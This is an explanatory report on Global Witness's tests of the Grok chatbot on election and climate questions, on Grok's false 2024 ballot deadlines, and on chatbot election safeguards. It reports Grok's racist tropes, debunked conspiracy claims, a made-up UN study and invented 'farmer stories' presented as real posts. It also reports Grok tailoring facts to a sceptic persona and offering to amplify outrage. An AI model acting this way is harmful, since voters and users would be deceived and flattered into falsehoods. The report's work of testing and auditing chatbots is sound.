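# Global Witness's tests of Grok and other AI chatbots on election questions

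## Global Witness, Grok and how chatbots answer election questions

In 2024 Global Witness, a non-profit that investigates and campaigns on environmental and human rights abuses and on digital threats to democracy, tested how the chatbot Grok answered questions about that year's US presidential election. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and built it into X, the social media platform formerly known as Twitter, which Musk has owned since 2022. Global Witness reported that Grok's answers included insults and racist tropes about the candidates, long-debunked election conspiracy theories, and slanted hashtag suggestions. It also ran a related test that summer on the UK general election of 4 July. In *New investigation reveals political bias on X's AI chatbot*, it described bias in the posts that Grok suggested to users before the vote.

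Both were small prompt tests of Grok alone, in which researchers put chosen questions to the chatbot and reported the notable answers. Global Witness did compare ChatGPT, MetaAI and Grok in late 2025, but its questions were about climate change, according to Common Dreams' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025).

### Why Global Witness took up elections online

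Global Witness investigated bots on social media before it tested chatbots. Shortly before the UK election, it argued that bots, software-run accounts that pose as people, drown out real voters, and that the design of social media platforms makes them easy to exploit. It expected the problem to grow because generative AI makes it quick and cheap to produce text that passes for a human's. Its investigation found ten bot-like accounts on X that had posted more than 60,000 times since the start of the campaign and received an estimated 150 million views. A second investigation covered 45 accounts with around 610,000 posts and more than four billion impressions since late May. The Star's *Bot-like accounts on X fuel US political conspiracies, watchdog says* (2024) reported that these accounts were amplifying conspiracy theories about US politics after the UK election.

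Outsiders can rarely prove that an account is a bot. In its UK investigation, Global Witness looked for accounts with at least three warning signs, including near-constant posting, then manually removed any that seemed to belong to real people. It gave X the list and asked the company to investigate, but X did not respond to the findings.

The group publishes its results alongside demands on the companies concerned, which is a reason to read them with some care. But it has also published results in the platforms' favour. Before the UK election, Global Witness (2024) and its partner Democracy for Sale tested whether TikTok and YouTube would accept a set of prohibited election ads, and both rejected them.

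### Grok in mid-2024 and now

xAI announced Grok in November 2023, after a few months of development and only two months of training. As Briefly's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable* recounts, the announcement promised "a rebellious streak", a readiness to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and real-time knowledge of X. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots that he considers left-leaning, according to PolitiFact, and xAI trained Grok partly on X posts.

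In the summer of 2024, only paying X subscribers could use Grok. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* noted that xAI placed few limits on its output. Grok's new image tool would draw a well-known businessman taking cocaine, whereas OpenAI barred its own image generator from making pictures of politicians, among other things. xAI had some restrictions too, but had not published its exact policies.

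With the "spicy" label, xAI was advertising a chatbot that refused less. This bears directly on elections because refusing to answer is one of the main safeguards a chatbot can have. A safeguard is any measure that limits or corrects what a chatbot says, and other examples are a warning or a link to an official site.

X users can now ask Grok a question by tagging @grok in a post, and it often replies in a public post of under 450 characters. xAI has since become X's parent company and now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

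### From question to answer

Every chatbot is built on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Training ends well before the model's public release, so the model alone has no information about a candidate who entered the race last week. Developers fill this gap with retrieval, which fetches posts or web pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

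Suppose a user asks how late she can register to vote in Ohio. Software around the model turns her question into one or more searches, which return a handful of results. In Grok's case, these can include posts on X as well as web pages. The software adds the text of the results to the model's input, along with the question and the developer's standing instructions about tone and content. The model then generates an answer from this input, a fragment at a time. Its training affects how it interprets the results and how much weight it gives each one, and it also draws on that training for whatever the results leave out.

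Part of what the user sees may therefore be surfaced content, which is material that other people wrote and the chatbot shows, quotes or summarises. The rest is the model's own text. An insult aimed at a candidate could come from a post the search had just found or from patterns the model learned in training. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes the data-ethics lecturer Patrick Hall, who pointed out that language models repeatedly produced antisemitic and Islamophobic text before November 2022. OpenAI has since employed large numbers of workers to remove toxic material from its training data.

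Factual errors can enter an answer at three points.

Errors can come from the source, since a faithful summary of a post that contains a false claim will also be false. A chatbot that draws on X is more exposed to this than one that uses only election offices and news sites, because anyone can post on X and some accounts post very often. All ten accounts in the UK bot investigation had days with more than 200 posts. The investigation did not examine whether posts from such accounts influenced Grok's answers.

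A model can also misread a reliable source. An official page may list different deadlines for registering to vote, requesting a postal ballot and returning it, and a chatbot could cite that page but give the wrong deadline. It might also mistake a joke for news.

The remaining possibility is that no source exists. A model produces likely text, which can include studies or court rulings that aren't real. The Nerve reported that in the 2025 climate test, Grok answered a question about net zero with a UN study it had made up.

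A user who reads only the answer has little chance of telling these errors apart. A tester can do so by comparing the answer with the cited pages, if the chatbot shows what it retrieved. The distinction matters because the errors need different fixes. Removing unreliable accounts from the search results deals with false posts but does not prevent misread deadlines, and catching an invented study requires checking that the cited document exists.

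### Three kinds of election question

Election questions also differ in what counts as a right answer. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* divided its six test questions into basic election information, policy, and claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The disputes over Grok fit better into slightly different categories: voting procedure, claims about candidates, and conspiracy claims about past elections.

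Questions about voting procedure are the easiest to score because an election office has the correct answer to each. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) lists how to register, when the primary is and where their polling place is as typical of what Americans now ask AI platforms. US rules vary by state and dates pass, so a correct answer about Ohio in June is no evidence about Texas in October. A proper test therefore has to ask about many places and repeat the questions as the vote approaches. Errors on these questions can keep someone from voting, but they are also the ones a company can most easily guard against, by sending users to an official site. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported that X changed Grok after it gave out false ballot deadlines in 2024 and several states complained.

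Claims about candidates mix fact, such as whether a senator voted for a bill, with judgement, such as whether she is fit for office. A tester can check the factual claims one by one, but official sites can't settle the judgements. To detect a slant, the tester needs to ask the same question in the same words about rival candidates, and to repeat it many times for each because a chatbot's answers can vary. A single nasty answer about one politician doesn't show how often the chatbot gives such answers or whether it treats the opponent any better.

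The facts about past elections are settled for conspiracy claims such as the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential race, so a test of these claims should vary the wording of the question. A user who asks neutrally whether there was fraud may get quite a different reply from one who assumes there was. Global Witness's climate test shows how large the gap can be. According to the report's text in the AI Incident Database, the investigators presented the chatbots with two invented users, one who followed mainstream institutions and a sceptic who preferred alternative information. All three chatbots gave the mainstream user reasonably balanced and reliable information. Meta's gave the sceptic broadly the same information. Grok's answers changed the most, and it recommended a list of "climate truth-tellers" to the sceptic. If the investigators had asked only as the mainstream user, they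 would have found little wrong with any of the three.

### How many voters ask chatbots

The best-known British figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Its *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, used chatbots around the 2024 general election to find information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". The full paper, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), gives the period as the week before the election.

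The survey question was broader than either description. The researchers surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the vote and asked whether, in the last four weeks, they had sought information or advice from a chatbot on a list of topics, one of which was "UK current affairs or political issues (including information about the UK general election)". Someone who asked ChatGPT about immigration policy in mid-June, without the election in mind, would count. The 32% is a share of the 1,024 chatbot users in the sample, about 330 people, and the 13% is those same people as a share of everyone surveyed. When asked separately where they had found out about political issues over those four weeks, 9% of respondents named AI chatbots, against 54% for television and 36% for social media. So roughly a tenth of eligible voters took some kind of political question to a chatbot, but neither survey question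 measured election queries separately.

Pew Research Center asked Americans a narrower question and found a smaller share. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. Pew surveyed 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October, about two to three weeks before the midterms. Eight percent of adults is around 20 million people, which is consistent with the "millions" reported by McQue (2026). *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes chatbots that get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates.

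*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked the accuracy of things they had heard or read. Only 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, and the same share wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. These figures come from 427 people and have a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. They imply that about 3% of all U.S. adults asked chatbots about the practical details of voting, and nearly twice as many used them to check facts. Voting procedure is easier to test than claims about candidates and issues, but fewer people asked about it.

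Pew's 8% amounts to 15% of American chatbot users, but this figure is not comparable with the British 32%. The British question covered all current affairs over four weeks around a general election, while Pew asked about one set of midterms. Chatbot use had also grown considerably between the two surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) found that by June 2026 about four in ten US adults used chatbots to search for information, though only 13% used them to get news.

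Other American polls from 2026 show how much the wording of the question affects the result. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll by Change Research of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters, in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Some of them may never have done so. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), roughly 56% of 1,000 adults said that they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% may do so at least occasionally. Pew's figure is the best one for the midterms because Pew asked about that election and about what people were actually doing.

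None of these figures is specific to Grok. The British questionnaire listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and several others but included Grok only under "Other", and Pew's 8% covers all chatbots. A question about using chatbots also misses people who see Grok's public replies to other people on X or read the AI summary at the top of a search page. Change Research expected AI in search results to reach a much larger share of the electorate than chatbots would.

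## What Global Witness asked Grok and what it found

Global Witness published its US findings in a report called *Conspiracy and toxicity*, which Schroeder and Haller, in *Grok AI*, date to 29 August 2024. WIRED had already covered the analysis in July, under the headline *Elon Musk Is All In on Endorsing Trump. His Chatbot, Grok, Is Not*. One of the hashtags Grok offered, #WeBackBidenHarris2024, fits the earlier date, since Joe Biden left the race on 21 July. The answers WIRED described therefore came before late August, when X changed how Grok handled election questions.

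Schroeder and Haller, who work at the think tank Research ICT Africa, conflate the report with a separate case. They cite Global Witness for Grok's political content, but their example is Grok's false claim that ballot deadlines had passed in several states. Five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in most US states, complained about that claim in a letter to Musk (Fortune, 2024). Global Witness's findings were mostly about abuse, conspiracy theories and slant, which are harder to judge than a wrong date.

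### The US findings

Grok produced abuse about both main candidates. Its answers about Donald Trump contained insults and allegations, and its answers about Kamala Harris contained racist tropes.

Grok also repeated long-debunked election conspiracy theories. Schroeder and Haller write that it reportedly echoed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, but they cite the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, for this, not Global Witness.

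A chatbot that describes the fraud theory should also say it is false, rather than leave the user to decide. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), which put conspiracy questions to several chatbots and coded the replies, found that all of them tended to outline a theory and label it as a conspiracy theory. Grok's "Fun Mode", a setting for more irreverent answers, stood out because it was largely non-committal about whether the claims were true, often showed empathy with the user's question, and pointed users to further conspiracist material.

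Vice had found a similar split when it asked about Pizzagate, the false story from the 2016 election about a child-abuse ring at a Washington pizzeria. In Regular Mode, Grok replied that multiple organisations had debunked the story and that the city's police had found no evidence for it. In Fun Mode, it left users to decide for themselves and reminded them to think critically. Grok could therefore pass or fail on the same question depending on the mode. The mode also matters when judging the insults. Users who chose Fun Mode had asked for irreverence, though not racism, whereas abuse in Regular Mode would have reached users who had asked for neither.

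Global Witness also found that Grok suggested partisan hashtags as a way to get engagement, including #WeBackBidenHarris2024 and #VoteReform, which promotes the British party Reform UK. Whether this shows bias depends heavily on what the user asked. A pro-Biden hashtag is a reasonable suggestion for a post supporting Biden, but a user who asks only which tags will help an election post spread would be promoting a campaign without having asked to. Even then, Grok may have suggested a partisan tag because it was getting the most engagement on X that week.

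### Surfaced posts and invented text

Who is responsible for an insult depends on whether Grok took it from a post on X or made it up, though the difference matters little to the person reading it. If the insult came from a post, somebody on X wrote it, the search picked it out of a great many posts, and the model passed it on without a filter or a warning. X could have intervened at any of those steps. If the model made up the insult, xAI is responsible.

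A tester can often tell whether Grok surfaced a real post or invented one by searching X for the words. If they appear under a real account with a date before the test, Grok probably surfaced them. If the search finds nothing, Grok probably invented them, but this isn't certain because users delete posts and X suspends accounts.

Global Witness documented the problem most clearly in its 2025 climate test. Grok offered what it called "real farmer stories", posts about people supposedly harmed by climate policy, but the posts appear not to exist. This is worse than an ordinary insult or error because Grok presented its own text as other people's testimony. Readers who know that Grok draws on X have a reason to believe the posts are real.

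### The UK test and its slant

Global Witness's summary of the British test did not name the party that benefited from the bias in Grok's suggested posts. The best available clue is the hashtag #VoteReform, which points towards Reform UK, a party on the right, but a single hashtag can't establish the direction of the whole set of suggestions.

Retrieval could plausibly have produced it. In its separate study of bot-like accounts on X during the same campaign, Global Witness found five such accounts using the hashtag #labourlosing, and all five promoted Reform UK. So did two of the three it found using #stoptheboats, a slogan against migration across the Channel. It had no evidence that any party was paying for or using the accounts. If Grok chose its suggestions from whatever people were posting most, a handful of accounts that post hundreds of times a day could skew them without anyone at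 xAI intending it. This is a guess, and checking it would have required asking Grok for posts about each party in the same words, then tracing the suggestions back to the accounts behind them.

X does not appear to have replied publicly to either of the election tests of Grok. Its change in August followed the letter from the secretaries of state. Global Witness had asked X to investigate the bot-like accounts and to invest more in protecting democratic debate from manipulation. The group argued that X's rules already banned harmful bots and that the problem was enforcement. It also pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to reduce the risks they pose to elections, under threat of large fines.

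### What a handful of answers can prove

One racist reply about Harris in a prompt test is enough to show that Grok's safeguards don't always prevent such replies, but it can't show how often they occur.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a tester puts one question about a candidate to a chatbot 20 times, in a fresh conversation each time, and gets 5 abusive answers. The observed rate is 25%. The true rate, meaning the share of abusive answers over a very large number of runs, could be a good deal lower or higher. A standard way to put limits on it is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

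(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.25 and n = 20, the interval is (0.346 ± 0.213) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 11% to 47%. From 20 runs, the tester can't tell whether the chatbot is abusive one time in nine or nearly half the time. With 50 abusive answers in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 20% to 31%.

When a report quotes one bad answer without giving the number of runs, the range of possible true rates is much wider. One bad answer in 5 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%, while one in 500 implies a rate of about 1% at most. Even if none of the 20 runs had produced a bad answer, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

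These intervals reflect only the random variation in answers to one question, put to one version of the chatbot in one mode. They don't account for how the testers chose the question. Investigators looking for failures will reasonably try questions that seem likely to produce them, so the resulting rate applies to such questions, which ordinary voters may rarely ask.

Still, even a rare answer reaches many people on a large platform. CJID's *AI Chatbots and the Spread of Disinformation Part 1* cites data obtained by Al Jazeera, according to which X users called on Grok 2.3 million times between 5 and 12 June 2025 to answer posts. If only one reply in a thousand were harmful, there would be 2,300 harmful replies in about a week, many of them visible to anyone reading the thread. Some harms also don't average out, since a racist answer about a candidate is still harmful even if the other 999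 answers are polite.

The argument from scale is stronger for Grok today than it was in the summer of 2024, when only paying subscribers could use the chatbot and an answer normally reached only the person who had asked for it. The argument also depends on how often Grok gives harmful replies. A rate of one in a thousand would mean a total of 2,300, while one in a million would mean two or three, and a regulator can't tell from a few striking examples which rate is closer. Global Witness had good grounds for asking X to explain the answers, but its examples can't be used to estimate how many voters saw something similar.

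### Bias or weak filtering

Grok's abuse of both candidates is hard to explain by political bias alone. A chatbot that leaned strongly towards Trump would probably not insult him, a point WIRED's headline made about Musk's own product. Weak filtering explains the pattern more easily. X contains a lot of hostile material about every prominent politician, and a chatbot that draws on it with few safeguards will repeat some of it about whichever politician the user names. The two hashtags also fit this explanation, since one favoured the American centre-left and the other the British right.

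But Grok could still be biased even if it abused both candidates. If it had insulted one candidate in 2 runs out of 20 and the other in 8 out of 20, for example, a report quoting one insult against each would make its treatment of them look equal, although it insulted the second four times as often. Even the full counts would not quite prove bias, because a chatbot that treated the two identically would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The kind of abuse also matters. Racist tropes attack a candidate for who she is, so counting them the same as a jibe about someone's record misses part of the harm.

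Later studies measured political lean more directly by keeping the questions the same. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Each time, they switched to a different system prompt (the standing instructions that xAI gives the model) that the company had previously used, so any change in the answers had to come from the instructions or from chance. The newspaper concluded that xAI had repeatedly adjusted the public version of Grok in favour of conservative positions, sometimes after Musk complained.

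By October 2026, Grok clearly leaned Republican when testers forced it to choose. It picked Republicans in 92% of US races, while OpenAI's GPT picked Democrats in 97%, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). These results don't show whether Grok leaned the same way in July 2024, because xAI has changed the model and its instructions many times since. For the version Global Witness tested, weak filtering is the better explanation of the insults, and there is too little evidence to judge its political lean.

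### The climate test of 2025

Global Witness's climate test of Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI had a much better design. It ran during COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025. Global Witness's *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) includes the full prompts, so anyone can repeat the test.

The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) names the two invented users as Harry Smith, the sceptic, and April Peters. Each opened the conversation with a short self-description. Harry dislikes scientists, doubts that Covid-19 was real, thinks vaccines are dangerous and gets his information from online influencers. April takes the opposite view on each point. The investigators left climate change out of both descriptions to see whether a chatbot would guess a user's views on climate from their views on vaccines, and then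 adjust the facts to suit.

Both personas then asked the same seven questions in the same order. Among other things, they asked whether to worry more about the climate or the economy and whom to trust on the subject. They also requested two social media posts that would get a lot of engagement. The investigators used new accounts and a clean browser so that earlier activity would not affect the answers. When a chatbot offered to do more, they sometimes accepted, but only with a neutral "yes" or a click.

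Grok suggested that April follow climate scientists and journalists. It suggested that Harry follow people whom DeSmog, an organisation that tracks climate misinformation, lists as spreading it. It also made up a UN study for Harry, claiming that the UN's food agency had projected a 15% calorie shortfall by 2030 under net zero. When asked for an engaging post, Grok used the hashtag #ClimateScam and offered, unprompted, to "amp up emotional outrage" and add more violent imagery.

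ChatGPT also adapted to Harry, and The Nerve ranks it close behind Grok, but the published answers suggest a wider gap. ChatGPT told him that human-caused climate change is the scientific consensus and listed climate scientists first. It also named sceptics he might like, under a warning that many of their claims are disputed. Meta AI recommended much the same people to both users.

The two comparisons supply most of what the election tests lacked. April is a control for Harry, because Grok gave her accurate answers, so a general lack of knowledge about climate science can't explain its answers to him. Meta AI and ChatGPT are controls for Grok, because they show that a chatbot can be given the same self-description and still get its facts right. The comparisons help most in interpreting the hashtags. In 2024 a partisan hashtag could have fairly reflected the request, but here the request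 is on record and was neutral, and only the user's stated beliefs changed.

The design still has weak points. Harry's description combines his distrust of scientists, his views on Covid and his preference for influencers, so the test can't show which of them affected the answers. He also says he wants influencers "who I can trust to tell me the truth", and the third question uses nearly the same words to ask for people to trust on climate. A chatbot that responds with influencers is therefore partly following his instructions, although that doesn't excuse the invented projection. The investigators didn't include a third user without a self-description, which would have shown how Grok answers by default. Because they accepted some offers of further help, a chatbot that made more offers also had more chances to give a bad answer.

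Global Witness invited xAI and OpenAI to comment, but neither responded. The group called on regulators to examine how personalisation raises the risk of misinformation, and whether companies that profit from engagement design their chatbots to encourage harmful behaviour. It conceded that Grok had not drafted anything obviously illegal. This limits what British regulators could do, because the platform duties the group cited cover illegal content and content harmful to children.

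The persona test does not give a rate either. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* put Grok's misleading climate claims at about 10% of its answers, and said that no other major model produced them. If Grok adapts to its users as strongly as it did to Harry, the share would vary widely around that average, with people like April seeing few misleading answers and people like Harry seeing far more than one in ten.

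## False ballot deadlines in 2024 and how companies responded

Grok's best-documented election error of 2024 came up in ordinary use, whereas Global Witness found Grok's failures by testing it. Officials in the states concerned could check the 2024 error against their own election calendars.

Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people on several social media platforms were sharing a Grok answer that falsely listed nine states as past their ballot deadlines: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. If that had been true, the Democrats could not have put Kamala Harris on the ballot in states with about a quarter of the electoral votes.

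The deadlines were for parties to name their candidates, not for voters to register or return a ballot. Someone who believed Grok would not have missed the chance to vote, but might have concluded that Harris had no legitimate place on the ballot. According to The Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024), Grok's messages set off a public argument about whether her place on the ballot was legitimate.

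### The correct deadlines

On 23 July, PolitiFact's Jindal and Sherman (2024) set out the real position in *Post says there are 9 states where Biden's name can't be removed*, relying mostly on statements by the states' election offices.

| State | Deadline for the presidential candidates' names |
|---|---|
| Alabama | 23 August |
| Indiana | 10 September |
| Michigan | 26 August |
| Minnesota | 26 August |
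| New Mexico | 27 August |
| Ohio | 1 September |
| Pennsylvania | 27 August (for the state to send the names to its counties) |
| Texas | 26 August |
| Washington | 20 August (the state would accept a provisional nominee) |

The earliest of these dates was 30 days after Biden withdrew. Only Washington's fell before the Democratic convention ended on 22 August, but the state had agreed to accept a letter from the party naming its nominee, as it had for both parties in 2020. Alabama and Ohio had also had deadlines that conflicted with the convention, but their legislatures had moved them in May.

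Outdated reports about Alabama and Ohio can't explain the error, since even the old deadlines there, 15 and 7 August, had not yet passed. The secretaries of state who later complained did not identify the material behind Grok's answer. It could have come from a false post or a misread page, or it could have had no source. Grok may have confused the ballot deadlines with those for entering a party primary, which had long passed, but that is a guess. The Brennan Center argued that the question wasn't hard, because Biden was not yet the nominee and nothing prevented his replacement.

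The claim gained another error as it spread. Jindal and Sherman checked an Instagram post that credited Grok and listed the same nine states, but described them as places "where Biden's name can't be removed and no one can be added". The Grok answer that the officials quoted did not mention Biden's name. The post assumed that he was already on the ballot, but he wasn't on it in any state. In another version, Grok described the ballots as "locked and loaded" and joked that anyone who had missed the deadline could always run in 2028.

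The paywall and a disclaimer asking users to verify Grok's answers helped little once a subscriber copied an answer and posted it elsewhere. In their letter to Musk, published by the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), the secretaries wrote that the false information had reached millions of people. They gave no count or method, so the figure is best read as a rough claim about how widely the posts spread.

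### Ten days to a correction

Grok kept repeating the false deadlines until 31 July, ten days after Biden's withdrawal. X could have checked them, because Alabama's secretary of state had published the correct date on 21 July, and Indiana, Michigan and New Mexico did the same on 22 July.

Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told The Washington Post that X's first response to the error was "the equivalent of a shoulder shrug". He also rejected in advance the defence that Grok was only passing on what others had said in a public square. He argued that the owner of the square had introduced the false information itself and then been slow to correct it. X did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the letter, Fortune reported.

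Simon approached his counterparts in all nine states, and those in Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington joined him in signing the letter. Four of the five signatories were Democrats. The fifth, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, was a Republican appointed by a Democratic governor. The parties did not dispute the facts, though the list of signatories might make the letter look partisan. Alabama and Indiana, whose secretaries did not sign, had confirmed their own deadlines in July.

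X had already corrected the answer when the five wrote to Musk on 5 August, but they asked for a permanent safeguard. They wanted X to direct anyone who asked Grok about US elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, and pointed out that ChatGPT already did this.

On 21 August, X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada told Simon's office that Grok would now direct people who used election-related terms to Vote.gov, a non-partisan federal website. The officials had wanted a different site but welcomed the change. The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's announcement, *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024), describes the change as following their request.

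The officials' complaint is the documented cause of the change. No comparable evidence connects the change to Global Witness, whose report came out eight days after X informed Minnesota. WIRED's earlier coverage appeared three days before Biden withdrew, so it can't have dealt with the deadlines, though it may have added to the pressure on X.

### What a link to Vote.gov could fix

The new message directed users to Vote.gov for "accurate and up-to-date information about the 2024 U.S. Elections". Fernando reported that it appeared before Grok's own response, so Grok still answered the question. Voters could now reach a reliable site on how to register in one click, but Grok's answer could still include a wrong date.

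The message directing users to Vote.gov was easy to add and a real improvement for questions about voting procedure. It would have done less to correct the error about ballot deadlines that prompted it. Vote.gov exists to help people register and vote, so someone wondering whether Harris could still get on the ballot in Ohio would probably have had to go on from there to the state's election office. People who saw the claim on Instagram would not have seen the message unless whoever copied the chatbot's answer had copied the message too.

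The link also did not address most of what Global Witness had found, including insults and conspiracy theories, because it led to a page on how to register. Fernando noted that the change did not seem to address images either, at a time when people were using Grok to make large numbers of fake pictures of Harris and Donald Trump and post them on X.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had made the change, which was temporary. Even if his account is complete, one employee was able to alter which sources Grok used on a political question. This is harder for a user to detect than a false deadline, because an answer that leaves out critical sources can mislead even if every sentence is accurate, and a link to an official site would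 not reveal the omission.

In the second case, in November 2025, Grok gave some X users the false answer that Trump had won the 2020 election. This was a clear factual error, so it was closer to the false deadlines than to a dispute about slant. But it concerned a past result, which a safeguard for questions about how and when to vote does not cover.

### Refusals and links in 2024

X's competitors already had election safeguards before Grok's error, though their approaches differed. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict election-related responses in its Gemini chatbot. By August 2024, it was applying similar restrictions to AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results), Gemini's image generator, and AI summaries of YouTube live chats. OpenAI let ChatGPT discuss elections but sent users to CanIVote.org under its partnership with the secretaries' association.

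Google's approach was safer for accuracy, since a chatbot that declines to answer can't give a wrong date. But it also withheld the right date from people who wanted it, along with answers to harmless questions. OpenAI's approach kept the chatbot useful but relied on people following the link. X adopted roughly the same approach as OpenAI when it added Vote.gov to Grok, several months later and only after a public failure.

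### What the companies promised for the 2026 midterms

By 2026, the larger companies relied less on refusals and more on giving their chatbots official data. Much of that data comes from Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects voting information from state and local election offices.

OpenAI's integration was live across the US by 20 October, two weeks before the vote. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it adds registration rules, deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT's answers, with links to official sources. The company also arranged for live vote counts from the Associated Press in the US and Brazil once polls closed. This goes well beyond the link of 2024, because users no longer have to leave the chatbot to reach reliable data. But the integration seems designed for voters' questions, so if a candidate withdrew late again and someone asked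 about the parties' deadlines, ChatGPT would probably have to rely on an ordinary web search.

Google changed course more sharply. In June, Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) found that Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, were answering election questions, while a quick test of Google's default search still produced no AI summary. Three months later, Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) announced that Google was rolling out polling locations and registration deadlines in all three products. The Gemini feature was not ready that day, and Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) said only that it would arrive "soon".

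Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, kept the approach it had used since 2024. When a user asks about registration, polling places or election dates, a banner links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. Like Grok's Vote.gov message, the banner appears alongside the model's answer and doesn't correct it.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude searches the web when it needs to, using more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ran a search 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. The company concluded that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", which slightly overstates the results. The models answered the remaining 5% to 8% of questions from training alone, and may have had no data on who was running.

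The companies made promises about political slant and misuse as well as about facts. OpenAI bars political advertising and the use of ChatGPT for mass campaign messaging. It now responds to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that nobody mistakes them for photographs. X's link did not address that problem in 2024. Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and reported that the models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. This test measures whether Claude refuses the right requests, and has little bearing on whether it gives voters the correct date.

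Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both mark a model down in their tests for political bias if it declines to discuss certain political topics. He doubts that refusal is a sign of bias, and connects the idea that it is to complaints from the American right about censorship. He has a point, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss either party is unhelpful but even-handed. Still, the metric gives companies a reason to have their chatbots answer more political questions, which increases the harm done by bad answers.

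Bernard found that Meta's election statement contained nothing about safeguards for its chatbot and that Microsoft had apparently not updated its commitments from the previous election cycle. Perplexity, an AI search company, had opened an election information hub in November 2024, but it was no longer active.

xAI published the least of the major chatbot developers. Bernard wrote in June that it had no clear elections policies, and cited a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok would readily endorse candidates. The company took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Gizmodo (2026) reported, and its usage policy of 14 August calls it SpaceXSI. That policy, from SpaceXSI (2026), has no clause on elections. Some of its general rules would cover election abuses, such as the bans on deceptively impersonating a real person and on fabricating documents or evidence. But these are rules for users,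 and they contain no commitment about what Grok tells a voter who asks an honest question.

Published policies are weak evidence of accuracy. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The finding dates from May, before OpenAI's new data went live, so it can't show whether the integration helped.

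### Rules beyond the companies' own

These safeguards are largely voluntary, and the two federal bills that OpenAI supports would not change that. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. That ban would be a poor fit for Grok's list of deadlines, because the list was a mistake about election rules and many of those who shared it presumably believed it. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observes that neither bill appears to place a burden on the companies whose models produce deceptive media.

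X revised its civic-integrity policy in November 2025, according to *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* (Sifaoui, 2025). The policy deals with misleading content that could affect participation in elections. If X held Grok's public replies to that standard, a false voting deadline would plainly breach it, and X would be enforcing the rule against its own product.

European law puts more pressure on platforms, but it is also poorly suited to this kind of error. The British duties that Global Witness cited in its climate test would rarely cover an honest mistake about a ballot deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act is more promising because it requires platforms to reduce election risks. A regulator could ask why a platform took ten days to correct a known error, without having to show that any single answer was unlawful.

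## What larger audits found, from 2024 to the 2026 midterms

An audit puts a fixed set of questions to one or more chatbots and scores every answer by stated rules, which produces a failure rate. Global Witness's handful of examples could not provide one. Two audits from 2024 serve as a baseline, though neither tested Grok.

### The 2024 baseline

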